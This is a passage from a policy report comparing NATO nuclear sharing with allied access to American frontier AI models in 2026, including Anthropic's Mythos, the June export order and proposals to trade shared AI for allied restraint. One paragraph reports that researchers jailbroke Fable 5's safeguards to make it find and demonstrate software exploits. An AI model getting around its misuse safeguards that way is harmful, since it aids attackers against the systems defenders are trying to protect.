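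South Korea, which Bleek and Lorber use as their case study, fits this pattern. According to Lanoszka, it had a nuclear weapons program while hosting American troops and nuclear weapons, and Washington seemed to have shut the program down between 1974 and 1976. Concern about South Korea's intentions returned in 1977, when President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw American ground forces. The American nuclear weapons had not prevented the original program, though its outcome might have been different without them.

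Selection is a more serious problem for all these studies, because neither the United States nor its allies decided at random where the weapons would go. The Soviet threat gave West Germany reasons both to host American bombs and to want its own. A simple comparison would make the bombs look less effective than they were, because the hosts also had the most to fear. Refusals have the opposite effect. France turned away bombs for American fighter-bombers because it wanted control over them. If a study counts France as a country with a program and no American weapons, the hosts look more restrained by comparison, although the lack of American bombs did not cause the French program. Reiter recognises that threatened states may reject deployments, but emphasises another motive, the fear that the weapons would drag them into an unwanted war.

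The answer also depends on how scholars classify a few countries. Miller lists France among the states that had large numbers of American troops and American nuclear weapons, although it refused the fighter-bombers' weapons. He also lists Britain, but Britain had tested its own bomb two years before the first American atomic weapons reached Europe, so its case is not evidence that such weapons fail to prevent a program. *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* treats South Korea and Taiwan as allies that did not pursue the bomb, whereas Gerzhoy's count includes both. Many datasets, as Miller notes, omit West Germany. This omission makes guarantees look more effective than they were, because West Germany wanted a bomb despite a very strong guarantee.

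### Whether sharing increased the appetite

Strauss's requests give some support to the British fear that the joint fleet would increase West German interest in nuclear weapons. He wanted the West German forces to have weapons that could fire either conventional or nuclear warheads. By 1961, his government had accepted American nuclear bombs for its aircraft. When Washington pressed him that year to buy huge amounts of American equipment, he asked in return for more direct influence over the use of nuclear weapons on West German territory.

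But Strauss was asking for influence within the alliance, and his government had no weapons project at the time. American officials looked for evidence of secret nuclear cooperation between France and West Germany until at least December 1962, but the State Department reported finding nothing concrete. The evidence from Bonn mostly shows a growing desire for shared weapons rather than for a national force.

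The West Germans also had a reason to appear interested in nuclear weapons. Washington was offering the fleet partly to prevent a West German bomb, so firmly renouncing the bomb would have weakened their claim to a share in the fleet. Lanoszka writes that they privately assured the Americans that they did not intend to seek nuclear weapons, while keeping their public position ambiguous. Their ministers argued that the fleet would strengthen moderate leaders at home, and other politicians hinted that its failure could encourage nationalism. Some of the interest that worried American officials may therefore have been a bargaining position.

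Sharing could also make an ally want nuclear weapons more by provoking its rival. Lanoszka accepts the historian Marc Trachtenberg's argument that Khrushchev started the Berlin crisis of 1958 because he feared that West Germany would gain access to nuclear weapons. If so, that prospect led to Soviet pressure that made West Germany less safe and gave it more reason to want them. But this effect was not strong enough to make West Germany restart a weapons project during the crisis.

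### Two-key weapons, joint ownership and consultation

None of the four allies gave up a weapons project because it had received two-key weapons. Britain took the Thors and kept its own bombs, while France went ahead with its test and ended the project that West Germany and Italy had joined. Two-key weapons may have helped keep West Germany and Italy from starting again. This is consistent with the two countries' behaviour, with Reiter's statistics, and with Lanoszka's view that a protector can discourage interest in nuclear weapons more easily than it can eliminate that interest later. But the weapons came with an American guarantee and American troops, and Washington never withdrew one of the three from either country while leaving the others in place, so their effects are hard to separate.

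The allies never owned a warhead jointly, so we can observe only the effects of offering joint ownership and then dropping the offer. West Germany had stopped its weapons work two and a half years before Herter proposed the fleet, so the proposal was not the cause. According to Miller, Gerzhoy's evidence suggests that abandoning the fleet weakened West German confidence in American protection and led Bonn to consider nuclear weapons again. This is the best evidence that joint ownership mattered to the West Germans. But Bonn's renewed interest did not become a program, so West German restraint did not require joint ownership. The promise of a fleet, while it lasted, may still have helped Adenauer and Erhard resist domestic pressure for a national force.

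Consultation came last, when West Germany had gone eight years without a weapons project, so the Nuclear Planning Group could at most have helped to prevent a new one or made the Non-Proliferation Treaty easier to accept. It did not reassure West German leaders quickly. Lanoszka quotes a description of the mood at a meeting of their National Defense Council in January 1968, nine months after the group first met, as "heavy and despondent". Kiesinger complained there that the draft treaty was inflexible. The superpowers then made concessions unrelated to nuclear planning, limiting the treaty's initial term to 25 years and letting Euratom's inspectors check West German plants. By the time West Germany signed, it had these concessions, a new government and a seat in the planning group.

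## Allied access to American frontier AI in 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. The same skill can help a bank repair its systems or a hacker break into them, so Anthropic kept the model from the public and offered it to vetted organisations for defensive work, in a program called Project Glasswing. This was access-sharing, because Anthropic let others use the model and could stop them at any time. Allied governments soon asked to be included.

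### Who got in first

About 50 partners joined Project Glasswing at the start. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) names nine of them, all American, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The US government was also an early partner, according to Bellan's *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15+ countries* (2026).

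Britain had the best access of any ally. According to Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026), only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate Mythos at first. CPO Magazine reported that some British organisations also had early access. Anthropic did not explain the choice in its public statements in June. The most likely reason is that Britain already had a government body that tests frontier models, the AI Security Institute. Such a body can offer a developer expert testing, which a ministry worried about its own networks cannot. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the institute among the groups that tried to break the safeguards of its next model before release. But that testing took place shortly before June, so it does not prove why Britain was chosen in April.

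By mid-May, according to Semafor, Anthropic had refused to give EU regulators access to Mythos, while OpenAI had said it would give the EU access to its latest model. Germany had been asking for Mythos since April, according to the Armenian news article *ՆԱՏՕ-ի գագաթնաժողովի շուրջ արհեստական բանականության անվտանգության հարցեր են առաջանում* (mitk.am, 2026).

Semafor reported that three Japanese banks received access to Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, but it did not say that the meeting led to the access. If the meeting did, the American government was already influencing who got the model, although Anthropic formally made the decisions.

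Anthropic relented at the end of May and told the European Commission that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 2 June the company added 150 organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, but declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). NATO was among them, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

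The expansion did not closely follow America's alliances. India also received places, though it has no defence treaty with the United States. Nasscom, India's software industry association, had reportedly written to Anthropic to say that Indian companies maintain code used around the world (The Tech Portal, *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### The order of 12 June

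On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners received it.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Bloomberg saw a copy, and Business Standard republished its report as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

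The licence requirement also covered what American law calls deemed exports, in which a foreigner inside the United States receives controlled technology. It therefore applied to a German engineer in California as well as a German ministry in Berlin. The ban explicitly included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Britain received no exemption, despite its early place in the queue.

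Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, the order was also a change of course for the administration, which had moved a year earlier to scrap its predecessor's limits on AI chip exports.

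Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restriction was necessary. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic answered that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. The company was defending its product, so its judgement that the finding was minor deserves some caution, but government testers could check its claim about the other models.

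A second explanation is that fears that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos partly drove the order, according to a Semafor report summarised in techyes' *Anthropic fable mythos ban ai shutdown* (2026), a copy of coverage by The Verge. Anthropic was also in a long dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" in March after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. Brad Carson, who heads the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that such decisions must be insulated from "impulse and political favoritism". None of these explanations involves anything an ally did, but European governments still lost access to two models.

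### How the restrictions ended

The Commerce Department relaxed the order for Americans first. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The permission covered more than 100 companies and institutions, which The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) describes as American.

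On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The requirement had lasted eighteen days. Lutnick said publicly that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

Anthropic made several promises to the American government:

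- to give it early access to important new models and their safeguards, so that it could test them before release
- to tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to set aside staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

The company also trained a new filter that blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases. The filter blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one, and it applies to users everywhere. Customers in allied countries therefore got back a slightly more restrictive model than the one they had lost, on terms that Anthropic had worked out with Washington.

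Allied leaders had a chance to object to the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a working lunch with them at the Group of Seven summit in France that month, and wider access to Mythos reportedly came up at the summit. But according to DW, citing a copy seen by Reuters, the conditions Lutnick set out concern Anthropic's own conduct, such as finding and fixing security risks. The allies may have helped to shorten the ban, but there is little evidence that they did.

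Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the American organisations that the government had approved, and said it would "continue to coordinate with the government" over access for its foreign partners. The law no longer required a licence, yet the company was still consulting Washington before restoring allies' access. This informal arrangement may matter more to allies than the order, since they can read an order and see when it ends.

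### ENISA's wait, and the newer models

The White House also limited OpenAI's newest model to a small group of American firms it had approved, mitk.am reported in early July. A second American supplier is of limited help when the same government can restrict both, although OpenAI's offer to the EU had looked in May like a way around Anthropic's refusal.

The offer was still worth having. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and said the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). These included GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release only a week earlier. ENISA received Mythos 5 three months after the first partners did, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*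 (2026) reported.

The September announcement does not necessarily contradict the reports that ENISA got access in June. The June offer was for Mythos Preview, the April model, which Anthropic replaced as its leading cybersecurity model a week later. ENISA could have used the older model all summer and still lacked the newer one. For more than two months of ENISA's wait, no licence requirement prevented access. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" for the result and did not mention the American government.

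On 9 November Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, and made access depend on a Cyber Verification Program. Each approved organisation's tier determines how it may use the model for security work. Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur, India, was among the first to announce its approval, but did not say which tier it was in. Access had begun with a list of invited partners and was becoming something closer to a licensing system run by Anthropic.

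The latest step, reported on 1 December, was for American officials only. Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to vetted US public-sector cybersecurity teams through AWS GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Approved customers there can use the model on work that falls under American arms-export rules.

The value of a place in the program is hard to measure. Some of the early partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, by their own count. Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the partners repaired. More concretely, the contractor Booz Allen said that one analyst had reviewed eight working systems in twelve days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. If that is typical, an ally that joined three months late lost much repair time while others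 were already using the model.

### The terms of access

American warheads in West Germany were kept on West German airfields, where German troops could have seized them. An ally with access to Mythos has no such opportunity, because the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stay on servers run by Anthropic or an American cloud company, and the ally sends requests over a network. A cloud company could place those servers in a European data centre, but the host government would still not have a copy of the weights that it could run by itself.

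| | Allied and partner bodies | American government |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Servers of Anthropic or a cloud company | The same, and since December a separate government cloud |
| Permitted uses | Defensive security work; set by tier since November | Defensive work, and reportedly offensive operations |
| Who can end access | Anthropic, or the American government by order | Anthropic |
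| Known promises in return | Security requirements for entry | None found in Anthropic's statements |

The difference in permitted uses is larger than the official descriptions of Glasswing suggest. Allies were receiving help to fix their networks, while the United States was also exploring how to break into other people's networks. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* cites a Financial Times report of 4 June that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, to use Mythos for "offensive cyber operations" and had placed engineers inside the agency.

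With hosted access, a government that wants a model to search its most important networks has to show the provider what is in them. India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has access to Mythos but runs only small experiments with it. A senior official told The Indian Express that the agency was wary of exposing large amounts of sensitive data to a system it has limited direct control over. For Fable 5, Anthropic also requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. This is a reasonable precaution against hackers, but it is awkward for customers with sensitive data, such as foreign ministries.

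The model would be most useful on the systems that governments are least willing to let it access. CERT-In therefore tested it on smaller sets of data. If allied agencies do the same, their access will be less useful than one would expect from the number of member countries.

Withdrawal was the harshest term in practice. In June it took effect within hours, and allies had no notice, no right of appeal and no say in the conditions for restoring the service. The harm was limited because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were three days old and Anthropic's earlier models kept working. A similar order against a model that hospitals and power companies had used for a year would do much more harm.

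No ally is known to have promised restraint in return for access. In the published commitments of June, Anthropic made promises to the American government. Partners had to meet security requirements, but the reports on Britain, Japan and ENISA do not mention a promise to give up a national model. Governments may have given private assurances, but Washington had little reason to ask for them, since it could stop the service at will. Some researchers have proposed that Washington trade access for restraint, but in 2026 it mostly made deals with American companies.

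### Ankara, Brussels and Canberra

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the ban ended. Helen Popp, Estonia's ambassador for cyber policy, said before the summit that AI was changing the threats to NATO, which had to adapt. Who would receive the best models was discussed only informally, as Stanciuc had predicted. The leaders said in their final declaration that they were building a "transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *NATO allies reaffirm commitment to Article 5 of Washington Treaty*. A Romanian translation of the full text, Secunda TV's *Declarația Summitului NATO de Ankara*, contains nothing else about AI and nothing on guaranteed access.

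The sentence commits the allies to using powerful models but does not specify whose. The strongest models are American, so unless European governments also build their own, the commitment would deepen the dependence that had alarmed them three weeks earlier.

In an action plan on cybersecurity and AI published on 7 July, the European Commission called on Europe to "develop its own sovereign general-purpose frontier AI capabilities". It warned that without its own computing power, models and data, Europe would remain a vulnerable user of systems "that others can suddenly switch off". Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, cite these passages as a turn away from the Commission's earlier preference for regulating what others build. They doubt that Europe can follow through, because frontier models need cheap electricity, data centres, advanced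 chips and very well-paid specialists, and Europe is short of most of these.

Since the June order shut out Australia's security agencies, some of the debate there has instead been about getting a better place in the American system. After the American midterm elections in November, the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan said that Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, should not have lost access. She wanted priority for Australia, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. David Wroe of the organisation Good Ancestors welcomed her remarks and wanted the United States to build AI infrastructure in trusted countries, including Australia.

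Anthropic is considering Australia and a handful of other countries as a second location for data centres that train its models. This would be the first case in this report of a frontier model being trained on allied soil. It would give the host government some physical leverage, since it could cut off a data centre's electricity. But this would only be a power to refuse, much like West Germany's power to keep its aircraft on the ground. Australia would not own the model or be able to run it without Anthropic.

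### Whether the European plans came before the order

The timing suggests that the June order strengthened an existing wish for European models. On 11 June, the day before Lutnick's letter, a group of AI researchers published "Europe 2031", a scenario in which the continent becomes dependent on American AI and loses the ability to shape its own future. The French developer Mistral, founded in 2023, was in talks with European banks in May about a cybersecurity model similar to Mythos. The Verge described the shutdown as "fresh ammunition" for people already arguing against reliance on American technology.

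These examples do not settle whether a lack of access drives allies to build their own models, because both Anthropic and the American government refused access in 2026. Mistral's talks came before the government's order but after Anthropic had kept Mythos from EU regulators. European banks were looking for a substitute for a model they could not get, as one would expect if a lack of access does drive allies to build. Only a plan from before April would show that Europe wanted its own frontier models regardless of what Anthropic and Washington did. Mistral already existed by then, which is some evidence of this, but it is a private company and not a government program.

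The action plan reflects both refusals. According to Sevenard and Cook, the Commission complained that opaque processes often determine who can use frontier models. That complaint fits the spring, when Anthropic chose its partners without giving public reasons. The remark about systems that others can switch off fits June much better. The Commission published the plan only 25 days after the order, which is little time for a policy of this size, so officials had probably already been working on it and then sharpened the language. An earlier draft would show how much they changed.

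Funding decisions would be stronger evidence than wording. A budget for a European frontier model approved before April would count against the idea that the order caused the program, and one approved in July specifically to replace American models would count for it. The passages Sevenard and Cook quote set a goal but no sum, and they describe the execution as unresolved. The Commission's behaviour since September is another test, because ENISA now has the leading models of both American companies. If access can replace a European program, the Commission should gradually lose interest in building one, but by December it had had less than three months to do so.

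## Proposals to trade shared AI for restraint, tested against the nuclear record

No ally has publicly promised restraint in return for the access it received in 2026. Several researchers have proposed deals that would include such a promise, or at least give allies less reason to build their own frontier models. The deals differ most in how much the United States could take back. Access-sharing lets an ally use a system that its owner can withdraw, while control-sharing gives the ally a say or a stake that the owner cannot withdraw alone.

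### An American-led partnership and a chip agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that the United States train frontier models jointly with its allies and the leading Western AI companies. He expected that by 2030 a single training run might need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of electricity. The investment would total hundreds of billions of dollars, more than most companies or governments could risk alone. Possible members include Britain, France, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

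The allies would be able to use the finished model. They might access it over a network, or the partnership might send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and run it there. Belfield compares the second method to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations under inspection.

In return, the allies would contribute money, researchers, electricity and their place in the chip supply chain. If the partnership went well, it would absorb the remaining private and national frontier projects. Chipmakers might then sell their best chips to it first, and eventually only to it. An ally that joined would then have neither a frontier program of its own nor the chips to start one.

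The allies would have no vote. Belfield considers consensus, majority voting and votes weighted by contribution, but he expects the United States to avoid all three because they could produce gridlock or leave it outvoted. American officials would notify and consult the partners, who could object or leave. The computing clusters would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies, so a partner that left could not take the machines with it.

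Allies have accepted such terms before. Belfield's main model is the F-35 fighter program, in which a country's contribution determines how much technology it receives and how soon it gets its aircraft. He also mentions the less encouraging precedent of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb. Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists but had no part in its decisions and no access to the bomb after the war, and Britain then built its own.

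Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would support the partnership by refusing to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet the safety standards of a new International AI Agency. Belfield thinks the threat would work because chips go out of date too quickly for any country to rely on a stockpile. The agreement would begin with a registry of chips, using reports from as few as six companies, and later add audits and security features in the chips.

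Belfield calls this an NPT for AI, but he models it on Article III, which makes nuclear exports conditional on inspections. His chip agreement has no equivalent of Articles I and II, which forbid the spread of the weapons themselves, so a country could pass every inspection, import the chips and train its own frontier model. The pressure to give up a national program would come instead from the partnership, once it had first claim on the chips.

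The United States could break the deal by cutting its partners off. A few allies could do comparable damage, since the supply of advanced chips depends on companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield imagines the allies threatening to start a rival project with these assets, but he doubts the threat because the East Asian members rely on the United States for defence against China. He ranks the partnership above a private or purely national project on safety and legitimacy, but below both on feasibility.

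### Benefits or power

*Sharing the AI Windfall* addresses more directly what a state might want in return for restraint. The essay distinguishes benefit-sharing, which roughly preserves the balance of power between giver and receiver, from power-sharing, which shifts it. Money and monitored use of a model are benefits. Unmonitored access to the most advanced US models and rights over how the United States uses them are closer to power. According to the essay, a state that has to give up something as important as its own advanced AI program may insist on power-sharing.

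The reasoning is that the two sides would take unequal risks. A state that stops its program falls further behind every month. If it has received only revocable access in return, the United States could later cut it off and keep the technology for itself.

The essay applies this argument to China and suggests smaller trades for allies. Washington might offer monitored access in return for domestic measures against the spread of weaponized AI, or offer Taiwan protection and money in return for help with chips and export controls.

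The nuclear record only partly supports the argument. France would not accept a deterrent that depended on an American president. West Germany signed the NPT without ever controlling a warhead, but it had American troops on its soil and a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. It was also giving up a weapon it hoped never to use, whereas an ally without its own frontier AI might depend on a foreign supplier every working day.

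To make American promises more credible, *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests formal treaties, penalties agreed in advance, valuable assets held in escrow, and small steps that each side can reverse. With reversible steps, a state would pause its program but not dismantle it until the United States had kept its word for some time. West Germany kept a similar option through its civilian reactors. The option would lose value faster in AI, because a paused laboratory's chips age and its researchers find other jobs. The essay concedes that all of these tools may fail once one country is so far ahead that it can break promises with few consequences. In that case, an ally would have to receive its share of power early.

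*The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) proposes a milder trade, in which countries choose among several levels of cooperation. Countries at the lowest level would share basic research infrastructure and harmless data. Those that accepted more transparency would receive more advanced technology, and a government that withheld technology would have to justify it. Frazier acknowledges that members would lose some domestic control. In the essay's terms, this is mostly benefit-sharing, since the proposal calls for openness about national programs but does not require countries to end them.

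### Data centres in return for equal access

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wants allies to bargain with AI companies, a proposal he calls "compute for access". In a June 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he said that American developers lack the computing power to serve all their customers. A country that can get a data centre of about a gigawatt running within one to two years could offer it to a developer. In exchange, the developer would guarantee that any model it sells in the United States would also be on sale in that country.

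The host would provide land and electricity and perhaps waive some planning rules, though the American companies might pay for the buildings. Leicht's deal would not require it to renounce anything, including building its own frontier models, though he advises most countries against building them because he thinks they would waste the money. He would even keep a company such as Mistral in business as a fallback. His plan therefore relies on a prediction that a well-supplied ally would choose restraint, much as American officials hoped that a share in the joint fleet would keep West Germany content.

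He distinguishes three ways in which a supplier might abuse its position, and suggests a precaution against each:

- It might raise prices or offer weaker models. The ally should be able to switch suppliers easily.
- It might ration computing power in a shortage. The ally should buy from data centres in several countries.
- It might cut the ally off. The ally should run its most sensitive work on secure servers of its own and keep a somewhat weaker model in reserve.

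Leicht does not claim that these precautions remove the danger. He thinks an ally that ran its whole economy on domestic models in peacetime, just in case, would go bankrupt.

Leicht prefers contracts with companies because the American government tends to bring unrelated disputes into its technology deals. His example is the Technology Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States, which stalled after the Americans brought up food safety standards in December 2025. But OpenAI also backed out of its part of the British plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices. So either an American company or its government could break the kind of deal he wants. The host country's main remedy would be to stop running the company's data centre.

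### A partnership without the United States

In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey reject dependence on access altogether. They argue that even a guaranteed right to use an American model gives an ally no influence over how the developer trains and tests it or how fast development proceeds. They want mid-sized economies, in Europe and elsewhere, to pool their computing power, energy, researchers and data and build frontier models together. Sweden, for example, could supply low-carbon electricity and technical talent.

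Members would get guaranteed access to the models and a say in how the partnership built them. In return, they would contribute money and give up sole authority over their own contributions. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Under its plan, members would train the model together and each would run its own copies. No partner or foreign government could switch off a model that a member was already running, though a member that quarrelled with the others might not receive the next one.

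The partnership's largest problem is scale. The same article puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing power in October 2025 at 5 percent, compared with nearly 75 percent for American companies. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China, but that count includes Europeans and Canadians who have already moved to California. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey place some hope in distributed training, which lets data centres in different countries work on one model. They acknowledge that the newest methods are not yet proven at the scale of the largest models, and that pooling Europe's chips does not increase the total number available.

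Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, worked out what such a project might cost if it aimed for the frontier itself. His answer was roughly $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit opposition at home | about $80 billion |
| Staff | about $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | about $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the new centres open | about $25 billion |
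| Electricity and grid improvements | about $13 billion |
| American AI agents to help write code | about $3 billion |

Leicht's project would need about three million chips, though he warns that his figures for chips and data centres could be off by a lot. Even so, existing plans fall far short. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* counts over €20 billion in EU commitments to AI computing and five planned centres with more than 100,000 chips each.

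The United States could break up the partnership from outside by refusing to export the chips or by offering one member a better deal. Leicht thinks that Britain in particular might accept data centres and an exemption from export controls, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. Britain's separate arrangement at Nassau had complicated the joint nuclear fleet in a similar way. To deter American pressure, the members would threaten to withhold the Dutch machines and other supplies that American chip companies need. To discourage each other from leaving, they would commit most of their money in a form they could not recover if they left. The planners of the Multilateral Force had a similar rule, under which a partner that left in the first fifteen years could claim nothing.

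Leicht does not expect any of this to happen. He considers the project the only reliable answer if frontier AI proves as decisive as some fear and American policy remains erratic, but he cannot think of a treasury that would pay for it.

### The nearest nuclear counterparts

The matches in the following table are this report's own and do not come from the proposals. "Locked weights" are model weights on servers in an allied country that run only while the American side keeps renewing an electronic permission.

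| AI arrangement | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Who could stop its use | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The five American submarines offered to NATO in 1960 | The company or the American government | The ally uses the model every day, but could never have used the submarines itself |
| Locked weights on allied soil | A two-key bomb with a permissive action link | The United States, by withholding permission; the host, by cutting the power | A thief who defeats the lock can make any number of copies |
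| Jointly governed laboratory | The Multilateral Force | Depends on the voting rules | The laboratory could give every partner its own copy |
| Consultation without access | The Nuclear Planning Group | The United States | Several members of the planning group already had American weapons on their soil |
| European federal program | The European option | The federal government | A federation would have inherited British or French weapons, but Europe has no frontier model to inherit |

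Hosted access and locked weights are both ways to share access. The laboratory and the federal program would each share control, and consultation offers neither access nor control. Belfield's partnership is hard to classify because its members would pay for a joint project, as in the Multilateral Force, but would lack the veto that the unanimity rule gave each partner in the fleet.

Chip technology could give allies a similar veto. Belfield discusses several security features, including multiparty control, in which chips begin a training run only after every party has approved it electronically. He presents it mainly as a way to make stolen or diverted chips useless, and compares it to handing out vetoes. If allied governments were among the parties, the United States could not start a run on those chips without their approval.

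This would help an ally that feared an unsafe model, which is Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's main concern, but it would do little for one that feared losing access. Kennedy saw the same limitation in the joint fleet, where a partner could block a missile launch but not order one. An ally that depends on a hosted model needs a way to keep it running.

Locked weights could partly provide this, depending on how long each permission lasts. If the chips need a new permission every hour, a cut-off takes effect almost as fast as with hosted access. If they need one every six months, the ally has up to six months to find a replacement or negotiate. The United States could not stop misuse during that time, so it would probably offer long permissions only to the allies it trusts most.

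### Article I for AI

The wording of Article I causes further difficulties. If "model weights" replaces "nuclear weapons" and the other terms follow, it reads roughly like this:

> Each frontier-AI State undertakes not to transfer frontier model weights, or control over them, to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly; and not in any way to assist, encourage or induce any other State to train or otherwise acquire such weights, or control over them.

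The word "frontier" is a problem because a frontier model may be ordinary a year later. The NPT could define a nuclear-weapon state by a single criterion, whether it had exploded a device before 1967, and a bomb from that year is still a nuclear weapon. For AI, regulators have used the amount of computation in a training run, often with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but Belfield notes that they intend to raise it over time. A transfer that the article forbade one year would then be allowed the next.

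Copying undermines the ban on transfers. A government that sends model weights abroad keeps its own copy and the recipient can make more, whereas a government that hands over a bomb no longer has it, and inspectors can count the bombs on both sides. If the partners in the Multilateral Force had dissolved it, the warheads would have gone back to the United States, but a country that returned model weights would have to prove that it had kept no copy, which is close to impossible.

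AI weights could be stolen even if every government obeyed the article. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. The word "indirectly" might cover a company that left its weights unprotected, as in George Bunn's example of a bomb left in an unguarded house. But a treaty that treated every theft as a violation would punish the victim.

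A state could get around the article more easily through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, because no weights are transferred. The ban on assistance might apply, but any customer can save a model's answers and train on them. If selling those answers counted as assistance, the article would forbid most of the AI industry's exports; otherwise, a state could buy answers and use them to train a model closer to the frontier.

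Nuclear sharing had less of this weakness, because West German crews learned to deliver an American bomb but not to build one. An ally that uses a hosted model can learn how to build a competitor. Leicht's budget includes $3 billion for American AI agents that would write code for the allied project until it had a model that could replace them. Access to American AI would then help create the allied program that sharing was supposed to make unnecessary. Developers can forbid such use in their contracts, and Leicht reports that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for building rival ones.

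The article would also permit hosted use for any purpose. The user receives no weights and has no control, meaning the ability to run the model without anyone's consent, because the owner can end the service. The United States makes the same argument about its guarded bombs in Germany, but an ally cannot use those until the president releases them, while a hosted model is useful from the first request. A hostile government with an account could search a power company's software for flaws without anyone breaking the treaty. The American order of June 2026 went further than the article would, since it restricted foreigners' use of two models wherever the weights were.

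Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would be the hardest to control. Publishing the weights is a transfer to "any recipient whatsoever", so a state that signed would have to forbid it at the frontier. China, whose companies publish many of the best open models, would not be bound unless it signed too. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), which summarises the June interview, puts such models about four months behind the frontier. At that distance, the treaty article would delay the spread of a new ability by about four months.

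That is one analyst's estimate, and he expects the gap to grow. Companies behind the frontier learn by using and distilling the leading models, which becomes harder as American developers restrict access. How much the gap matters also depends on the task. ORF Middle East (2026) judges that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work, at a fraction of the price. Four months matters more to a bank's security team, which needs to repair its systems before attackers get a model that can find the same flaws.

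Different wording could close some of these gaps. The wording of the 1965 Soviet draft, which banned any right to participate in the "ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons, would cover hosted AI much better than the final text of Article I. But it would also forbid the access that allies are supposed to receive in return for restraint.

### Disputes over the nuclear comparison

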